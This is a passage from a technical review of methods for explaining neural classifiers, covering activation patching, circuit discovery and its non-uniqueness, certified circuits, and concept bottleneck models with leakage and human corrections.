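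Using the classifier's own activations doesn't solve this problem either, as the bird classifier with two activations shows. Its activations were patch + snow and snow, and u was (3, −1), so the margin in favour of "magpie" was 3 × patch + 2 × snow. The shortest route across the boundary to "crow" runs along u, and each step lowers the first activation by 3 and raises the second by 1. The patch therefore shrinks by 4 and the snow grows by 1. A perfect decoder would draw a bird with less white on its wing standing in more snow, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that snow favours the crow.

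Bender and colleagues' edits avoid this mistake if the features are the right ones. Bender and colleagues count an edit as evidence only if the real classifier's output changes for the decoded picture and a measurement confirms that the intended feature moved. However, the directions of sparse autoencoder features can overlap, so changing one feature may change more than one visible property.

Sometimes changing one property of a picture should also change another. A picture of the same person 30 years older should have greyer hair, because age causes grey hair, but a picture with blonder hair doesn't need more make-up. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, therefore add a causal model of the concepts, which determines what else should change when one concept is changed. They then calculate the probability that changing a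 concept would have produced the other class, given that the picture originally had neither the new value nor that class. Baia and Cavallaro avoid generating pictures by subtracting the embedding of a phrase such as "a baby" from the picture's embedding. Both approaches need a name for each concept, so they can't test a cue that nobody has named.

Real photographs provide a check that doesn't depend on a generator. Korot and colleagues ran such a check when they compared healthy and diseased foveas. Researchers could also measure how visible the vessels behind the retina are in new photographs and see whether the classifier's score rises with that visibility among people of the same sex, age and pigmentation.

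Another check is to repair the classifier. After a person had marked "tracks" as irrelevant to the type of railway car, Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier with edited pictures. They measured its accuracy separately for each type of car with and without the tracks, and the average rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. This improvement would be surprising if the tracks reflected only a tendency of the generator. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this kind of repair with four others, using little data and strong misleading cues, and found it the most consistently effective. But the repair depends on somebody deciding which changes are irrelevant. Anyone can do this for a freight car's tracks, but no ophthalmologist can tell by looking at an edited retina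 whether it is still a woman's.

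## Does opening the network yield one explanation or many?

An edited retinal image can show that a classifier responds to the vessels behind the retina, but not how the network uses those vessels to reach the answer "male". Researchers try to find out by tracing decisions through the network's layers. Careful traces of the same decision often disagree, even though the network carries out one definite computation for each input, and researchers are divided over how much the disagreement matters.

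### Why one word rather than another

Most of this research uses language models. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually pick out the word just before the prediction, "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. Yin and Neubig instead measure how each word affects the score of "barking" minus the score of a foil. With "crying" as the foil, the important word is "dog", and with "walking" it is "stop".

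The standard task for tracing decisions, indirect object identification, has the same form. The model reads text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers commonly measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so they are explaining why the model chose one name rather than the other. If a component only predicts that some name comes next, it raises both logits equally and its effect cancels out.

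### Swapping activations between two sentences

Most tracing methods build on activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break down into three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all its activations.
2. Run it on a changed sentence that no longer supports the original answer. Here, one can replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John".
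3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the changed sentence, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

Suppose the margin of "Mary" over "John" is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the changed one. If overwriting one component with its value from the changed sentence lowers the margin from 3 to 1, that component accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the two sentences. Patching here compares two sentences that differ in a single word, which is the kind of pair that Lipton's difference condition works best with.

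Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the original sentence into the changed one. The two directions can give different results. If two components both carry the name and either is enough, overwriting one of them in the original sentence changes nothing because the other still works, but copying either one into the changed sentence brings back "Mary".

A circuit extends this to the whole network. GPT-2 small, the usual test model, has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process it at each word. Each component receives the sum of the earlier components' outputs and adds its own, which gives 32,491 possible connections. A program called ACDC works backwards from the output, removes one connection at a time, and restores it if the output changes by more than a set amount. Faster programs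 use gradients to estimate the effect of each removal. To test the resulting circuit, researchers disable everything else and check whether the model still chooses the right name.

### A traced answer about *The Lion King*

Unlike a circuit, which describes how a model performs a task, an attribution graph describes how the model reached one particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs with a replacement model, in which a network called a transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the blocks' output from their input instead of reconstructing the input. The graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution to a later feature or to the output, so a reader can follow the largest contributions back from the answer to the question.

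The early attribution graphs did not break down what the attention heads do, and Lindsey (2025) introduced a way to do so. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits between individual neurons instead, and find that a computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. The AI company Anthropic has tried using attribution graphs in assessing its model Claude Opus 4.6.

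*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts an example from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". The riddle takes two steps to answer, first from the film to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar, who killed Simba's father. Goodfire drew an attribution graph and found a group of 18 neurons connected with the film. When Goodfire removed those neurons, the model answered "Simba", as though it had stopped after the first step. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

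This answers the contrastive question "why Scar rather than Simba?" by pointing to 18 neurons inside the model, and an intervention supports the answer. It doesn't show whether the model needed all 18, or whether 18 others would have had the same effect.

### Two rules with the same outputs

A much smaller problem shows why there might be several answers. The XOR function takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The not-both rule, "A or B, but not both", describes this function, and so does the either-alone rule, "A without B, or B without A".

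| A | B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules give the same output for every input, but for different reasons. Suppose A and B are both 1, and someone asks why the output is 0 rather than 1. Under the not-both rule, "A or B" counts towards 1 but "both" overrides it, whereas under the either-alone rule nothing counts towards 1.

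An interchange intervention might show which rule a network uses, which no test of inputs and outputs can do. To test the not-both rule, a researcher guesses that a certain neuron stores "both". When A and B are both 1, the rule outputs 0, but it outputs 1 if "both" is given the value it would have if only A were 1. The researcher makes the same change in the network by running it with both inputs at 1, replacing the neuron's activation with the one from a run where only A is 1, and checking whether the output becomes 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the rule give the same output. Ordinary patching shows that a component affects the output, while this measure shows whether the effect is the one a particular algorithm implies.

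Two different explanations can both get a perfect score on the same network. For example, a network could have three neurons in its first layer, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". In the second layer, one neuron adds up all three, which gives "A or B", and another copies "both". The output is 1 if the sum minus the copy is more than 0.5. The either-alone rule matches this network perfectly in the first layer, and the not-both rule does so in the second. If both inputs are 1 and a researcher raises "A without B" to 1, the sum becomes 2 and the copy stays at 1, so the output is 1, as the either-alone rule predicts.

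Here the two explanations don't really conflict, because each correctly describes a different layer. But someone who tested only one layer and one rule would get a perfect score and might think the question was settled.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

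They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. The number is high because a neuron's activations can often be divided into "0" and "1" at more than one threshold. If a neuron's activation is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one input on and 2 with both, a threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Each additional neuron multiplies the number of possible interpretations.

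Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms instead of circuits. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to search for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to four gates, perhaps because the network then had fewer neurons available for each gate.

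These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so they would count the two correct descriptions of the invented network above as incompatible. A perfect circuit also shows only that part of a network can compute XOR alone, not that the whole network computes it that way. Still, researchers commonly use these criteria to support claims about mechanisms, and here the criteria would have supported tens of thousands of claims.

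XOR is also an unusually simple task, with only four input combinations, so Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

### Different circuits in the same language model

The problem does appear in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit that produces the right name when everything outside it is set to zero. They then searched again, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every name right but shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. By chance, they would have shared about 46. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had 11 connections in common,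 and twenty found without it had 20 in common.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a small core that every circuit might need. They found three connections that by themselves chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of them in the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, so none was indispensable. But cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, which suggests that the three matter a great deal as a group. When they excluded all three from the search, the circuits for the whole task were right only 52.3% of the time. They found good circuits without the three only after splitting the task by the order of the names in the sentence.

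Their explanation for the variety is that the contributions of a model's components add up, and many different selections have nearly the same sum. Suppose six components contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the margin, and a circuit passes the test if its contributions reach 7. The pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} all pass, and no two of them share a component. Yet the network uses all six components, and a list of their contributions would be a complete and unique account of the margin. The multiplicity comes from looking for a small set that is enough, as it did with the thousands of minimal concept sets for a single photograph.

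*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found different circuits, but the differences were superficial. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five models a copying task in which the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, but connections found with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions confirmed that the models' activations for common and rare words were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program picks one of many equivalent circuits, so a difference between two circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms.

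To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Removing components confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different parts of the models. In these models, the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections.

### What two analysts would report

Two analysts who found different circuits could still agree about the model if the circuits were always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they would, using GPT-2 small and the task with two names. It varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a component, which changed sentences to compare, and how to measure success, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, such as "early layers, many components",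 modelled on the documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires.

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a claim. In the rest, no circuit met the required level of performance. Two randomly chosen claims differed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour lies in early layers and many components, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it lies in late layers and few components. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

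| Pairs compared | Share with different claims |
|---|---|
| All settings | 73% |
| Same measure of success | 59% |
| Same circuit size | 27% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42% |

Circuit size makes the largest difference. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs led to different claims, compared with 42% for random circuits. So the circuits contain real information about the model, but two analysts with circuits of the same size would still sometimes disagree.

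A claim about layers is little help to someone who wants to know why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". Mahale also produced claims for people affected by a decision, and these begin with the part of the input that mattered. The simplest version allowed only two answers, so random claims would differ at most about half the time. The claims still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

Mahale's circuits weren't equivalent in the way Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. Any two agreed 60% of the time on whether a given sentence came out right or wrong, hardly more than their overall accuracy would predict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies used different tasks and models. Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept the analysis settings the same and changed mainly the words, a much smaller change than Mahale made.

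The 73% figure deserves caution. It comes from one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on another model. The settings that produced no claim were unevenly distributed, so one measure of success accounts for 52% of the remaining claims but only a quarter of the original combinations. Circuit size is a result of the analysis rather than one of the seven choices, and it distorts any figure that combines circuits of different sizes.

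A third of the circuits also had only ten connections, and these chose the right name about half the time, which is no better than chance. Few analysts would offer one as an explanation. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were right 95% of the time, so better performance didn't make the circuits fail on the same sentences.

### How many neurons does "Scar" need?

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz did so for questions like the one about *The Lion King*, using three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the foil. In the *Lion King* example, the simpler question was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and the foil was "Simba". Yavuz measured the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba".

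| Model | Questions whose answer changed to the foil | Of these, questions where separate groups each sufficed | Neurons needed to change "Scar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed the answer, but changing it rarely required all 12 of the chosen neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, at least two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. An explanation that named any one of these groups would be correct about that group's effect.

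Separate groups were much more common when the model only slightly preferred its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This makes sense, because many small changes can reverse a narrow decision. Near-ties, which engineers often want to explain, are therefore the least likely to have a unique explanation of this kind. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the models are small, so the pattern needs confirmation.

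In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which lowered the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The neurons produced nearly the same output every time, and the model depended on that output without using it to distinguish Paris from Stockholm. By Lipton's difference condition, they help cause the answer but probably don't explain the contrast. The same could be true of Goodfire's 18 neurons, since comparing them with random neurons can't rule it out, and Goodfire doesn't describe in its public account how it removed them.

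How much each logit changes depends on how the neurons are removed. In Yavuz's three larger models, copying activations from the simpler question typically raised the foil's logit by 4.1 and lowered the original answer's by 3.7. Setting neurons to zero raised the foil's logit by only 2.7 and lowered the original answer's by 5.4. A switch from "Scar" to "Simba" could therefore mean that the neurons had been suppressing "Simba", or mainly that the model lost its support for "Scar" and chose the next best name.

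### Same performance, different internals

Explanations can also differ between networks. If a bank retrains its model, the new network may organise its computation differently. One XOR network might compute "A or B" and "both A and B" in its hidden layer, while another computes "A without B" and "B without A". Their outputs would be identical, but a correct trace of one would be wrong about the other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory accounts of which parts of the same input mattered. An explanation of a decision therefore depends partly on which of many equally good networks training happened to produce.

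This isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. If the bank replaced its loan officer with one who reached the same decisions for different reasons, an accurate explanation would change too. But an applicant who gets the same refusal twice, with a different reason each time, has little basis for deciding what to change.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some of the variety may come from methods that find explanations even where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately used a standard analysis that tested thousands of points without correcting for chance. The 2025 paper reports that sparse autoencoders, probes, circuit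 searches and matches to algorithms have similarly produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

As a remedy, the paper proposes running every method on a randomised copy of the network as well, and trusting a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. This would remove some false explanations but could still leave several true ones. The paper distinguishes two reasons for that. An explanation is underspecified if the evidence fits several accounts and is not enough to tell which is right, as when two XOR rules fit the same outputs. A behaviour is overdetermined if the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce it. Restricting the kinds of explanation one will accept helps with underspecification. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as disabling two components together, which is how Chen and colleagues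 discovered that their three connections mattered.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Pluralists think researchers were wrong to expect a single explanation. Williams and colleagues criticise the common ambition to find a network's true features, which assumes that every network divides naturally into parts. They argue that mechanisms exist at several levels and that none is more real than the others. The invented XOR network fits this view well because each of its layers supports a correct description.

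Different purposes can't account for all the variety, though, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the method fixed and still found many explanations. They add that scientists sometimes accept more than one explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

Another reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares this to constructive empiricism, the view in the philosophy of science that one can accept a theory for its correct predictions without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. Researchers could likewise use a sparse autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that these features are the model's own concepts. It would then be less troubling that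 two autoencoders trained on the same model find different features.

Even when an explanation is useful, it can matter whether it is the only one. Someone who wants to change "Scar" to "Simba" needs only one group of neurons that does it, but someone who wants to stop a medical classifier from relying on chest tubes has to find every route by which it does so, because removing one may leave another intact. For that purpose, an explanation that correctly describes one mechanism but misses a second is misleading as well as incomplete.

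Others want stricter criteria. An obvious one is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They prefer to require that an explanation cover all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

Some evidence suggests that stricter tests yield more similar circuits. When Chen and colleagues used a program that rewarded circuits only for choosing the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their connections. When the circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. Under the stricter test, a circuit has to match the model's mistakes and uncertainty as well as its correct answers, and fewer parts of the model can do that.

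The tests can also overstate how well a circuit performs. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that a circuit won't change if someone picks slightly different examples. To find the circuit for "African crocodile", for instance, they make 1,000 smaller sets from a set of crocodile pictures, dropping each picture with a probability of 60%, and run an ordinary search on each smaller set. A neuron belongs to the certified circuit if more than 95% of the searches select it, up to a small statistical allowance. If the searches disagree more than that, the method abstains and leaves the neuron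 out.

A short calculation shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose somebody replaces one picture. In 60% of the random draws, that picture is dropped anyway, so the search gets the same set as before. The replacement can therefore affect at most 40% of the searches, and a neuron selected in 95% of them will still be selected in at least 55%, a majority. In general, if p is the probability of dropping a picture and τ is the required share of votes, the guarantee covers

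r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1.17, so it covers one change. Larger sets of examples allow more dropping and stronger guarantees, up to 59 changes in the experiments.

Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and usually performed as well or better. On a task with two names, certified circuits in GPT-2 reached perfect accuracy with 13% of the connections instead of 30%. In an image classifier, the neurons left out of the certified circuit for "digital watch" mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches but aren't part of the watch.

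The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the other choices that Mahale varied. Two analysts using different search programs could therefore get certified circuits that differ. Hadad and colleagues, whose work Anani and colleagues discuss, instead guarantee that a given circuit keeps matching the model when the input changes slightly. Their method relies on exact verification, which so far limits it to small networks.

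Dropping the neurons for hands and wrists may also make a circuit a worse explanation. If the full network uses a wrist as evidence for a watch, a faithful explanation of its decision should include the wrist. On one collection of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the omitted neurons were harmful. But a circuit that classifies a photograph correctly can't explain how the full network misclassified it.

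The scores are high partly because the test gives each circuit only pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled everything "African crocodile" would score 100%. To explain why the network labels a picture "crocodile" rather than "alligator", a circuit would have to reproduce the network's margin between the two on pictures of both animals, including those the network misclassifies.

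## Does building the concepts into the classifier solve the problem?

Circuit searches try to work out, after training, which internal quantities produced a decision. Engineers can avoid the search by choosing those quantities in advance. They train a network to score a list of named concepts and then compute the class from the scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks and wrote it as

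prediction = f(g(x)).

The concept predictor g turns a picture x into one score per concept, and the label predictor f turns the scores into logits. They correspond to the encoder and the head of an ordinary classifier, except that each number g passes to f is the score for a named concept.

Suppose f is linear, without biases, and the model labels a photograph "magpie".

| Concept | Score | Weight for "magpie" | Weight for "crow" | Contribution to margin |
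|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black feathers | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | −1.0 |
| White wing patch | 0.9 | 3 | −1 | 3.6 |
| Long tail | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 3.0 |

The last column shows why the model chose magpie rather than crow. The model gave the wing patch a high score, and that outweighed the black feathers, which slightly favour the crow. The contributions add up to the whole margin, whereas concepts recovered after training usually leave part of it unexplained.

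A person who looks at the photograph may see that the white area is snow on the bird's wing and change the patch score to 0. This makes the logits 2.4 for "magpie" and 3.0 for "crow", so the predicted class changes to "crow". The person doesn't need to find a direction in the activations or worry about erasing something else along with it.

### The first results

Koh and colleagues tried the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, and on knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3. The team trained each model in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts, and in the sequential version it learns from g's scores. In the joint version, f and g learn together, so training can adjust g's scores to make the final prediction easier.

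| Model | Species wrong | Error in knee grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Trained without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Building in the concepts reduced accuracy somewhat for classifying birds but not for grading knees. Replacing just two concept scores with the true values lowered the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well a radiologist would correct the scores. For one joint model, whose training had put too much emphasis on the grade, corrections made the predictions slightly worse.

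The bird models that used concepts were also more accurate when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The model without concepts misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

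### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Few datasets come with 112 labelled attributes, so many newer versions use a language model to list concepts for each class and CLIP or a similar network to score them.

Others take the concepts from an existing network. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and have GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, name each feature. They treat each name as a hypothesis, so GPT-4.1 also labels whether the concept is present in each of up to about 1,000 pictures per concept. A new concept predictor learns from those labels rather than from the autoencoder.

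*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary classifier as the teacher for a bottleneck model. The program finds the pictures on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, looks for regions that the teacher uses and the bottleneck ignores, and adds the autoencoder feature that best makes up the difference. It repeats this until adding features no longer helps, then names the few it has kept. On six image and two text datasets, the bottleneck's accuracy stayed close to the teacher's.

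In both cases the result is a second classifier. If a hospital keeps using the original network, the bottleneck's explanations describe a different model, which may usually agree with the original but can reach the same class through a different computation.

How much accuracy a bottleneck loses now depends largely on its components. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared bottlenecks with unrestricted linear classifiers that used the same encoder. The table gives their accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each range covers results from four networks that supplied the concept scores for training.

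| Encoder | Unrestricted | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.3% | 85.6–90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3–92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4–93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6–96.1% |

With the best combination, the gap between the bottleneck and the unrestricted classifier was less than half a percentage point. The gap was much larger for ResNet50 on the task of recognising 365 kinds of place, where the bottleneck reached 35.4% and the unrestricted classifier 47.3%.

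However, high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts matter. In many label-free models, both g and f are linear, and two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. With enough concepts, f can undo g and classify the original activations directly. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law, these linear models still classified over 85% of the ImageNet pictures correctly. When they added a nonlinear step to g, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so even scores with meaningless names contained a lot of information about the class.

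### When a score encodes the class

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Leakage can be too small to notice in the scores. Suppose a branch hides a bird's wing. A score near 0.5 for "white wing patch" would then be a reasonable expression of doubt. But g may also have learned to tell the two birds apart by their heads, and give hidden wings 0.51 on magpies and 0.49 on crows. If f computes the margin of "magpie" over "crow" as

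400 × score − 200,

the margin is 4 for the first bird and −4 for the second. With only these two classes, the model gives the right one a probability of 98% each time. Its explanation for the first bird would be the white wing patch, which nobody can see in the picture, when the evidence was the head. And if a careful user changed the score to exactly 0.5, because the wing is hidden, the margin would be 0 and the model could no longer choose.

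One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottleneck models that do this. Whether it helps depends on the labels. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird data by majority vote, so all pictures of a species have the same concept labels, even for features a picture doesn't show. Under these labels, 0.51 rounds to a correct "present" for the magpie and 0.49 to a correct "absent" for the crow. The rounded scores still reveal the class, and the concept accuracy is perfect.

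Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same birds in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained new linear classifiers to predict the species from a model's concept scores, first raw and then rounded. The concept labels were either the majority votes or the original annotations of each picture. They examined a joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which, for each concept, passes f a list of numbers but shows the user a single score.

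| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per picture | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per picture | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

Rounding removed almost nothing when labels were assigned per species, and considerably more when they were assigned per picture. The concept embedding model was up to 15 points more accurate than its visible scores could support, so it also relied on information that those scores don't contain.

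For comparison, classifiers that received the true annotations of each picture identified at most 37.5% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat this as an upper limit. A single paid annotator labelled each picture and made mistakes, and a score can record how curved a beak is where the label only has "curved". Still, 37.5% is low enough to raise doubt that a model with over 70% accuracy identifies the birds through the listed concepts.

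A leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from a single training run. ECBM scored lowest because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

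### What it costs to stop leakage

Saralajew and colleagues then tried to keep information about the species out of the scores. They gave each concept its own set of weights, trained g without giving it the species, and let each score depend on only one small patch of the picture.

| What each score can depend on | Species accuracy from scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole picture | 72% | 95.8% |
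| A patch 33 pixels wide | 43% | 90.4% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 32% | 84.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 16% | 76.2% |

With patches 33 pixels wide, the scores contained about as much information about the species as the true annotations do. Letting g learn from the species again raised the first figure from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the models with small patches also used a different encoder.

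De Santis and colleagues use a milder remedy. They limit how many concepts contribute to a decision, which makes it harder for f to combine traces of the class from hundreds of scores. They found their bottlenecks more accurate than earlier ones that used equally few concepts.

### When the list is too short

A strict bottleneck can't separate two classes that have the same listed concepts. If the list covers only colours and wing patches, an accurate g gives crows and ravens the same scores. The margin between the two classes is therefore the same in every picture of either bird, and the model always predicts the same one, perhaps the one that was more common in training. The listed concepts can't explain why the model predicted a crow rather than a raven, because they provide no evidence for one over the other.

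Engineers often add a side channel, which passes f information about the picture that has no concept label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests such a channel on pictures of clothing. The channel's outputs hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the listed concepts identify, but varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts don't fully identify. Overall accuracy barely changed even when up to 55% of the concepts were missing. The model thus relies on unlabeled outputs in just those cases where somebody would want to know why it chose a shirt rather than a T-shirt.

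Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks this drawback is worth accepting because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled activations identified 73.3%. Training penalised the hybrid for errors that remained after all its concepts were corrected, which pushed it to use the concepts where they helped. For the average species, the hybrid and the strict model shared 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points.

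Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as the strict model does, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is fair for the question "why this species?" but less reassuring for "why this species rather than that one?", because two similar species may share their five largest weights and differ only in the unlabelled activations.

### Corrections that make things worse

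People rarely have time to check every concept, and correcting only some of them can do harm. In the magpie table, the margin was −1 × feathers + 4 × patch + 2 × tail. Suppose a magpie is in poor light with its tail out of the frame, and the model scores the feathers 0, the patch 0.2 and the tail 0. The margin is 0.8, so the model is right, because its two mistakes partly cancel out. If someone corrects the feathers to 1, the margin falls to −0.2 and the class becomes "crow". Correcting the patch to 1 as well raises the margin to 3.

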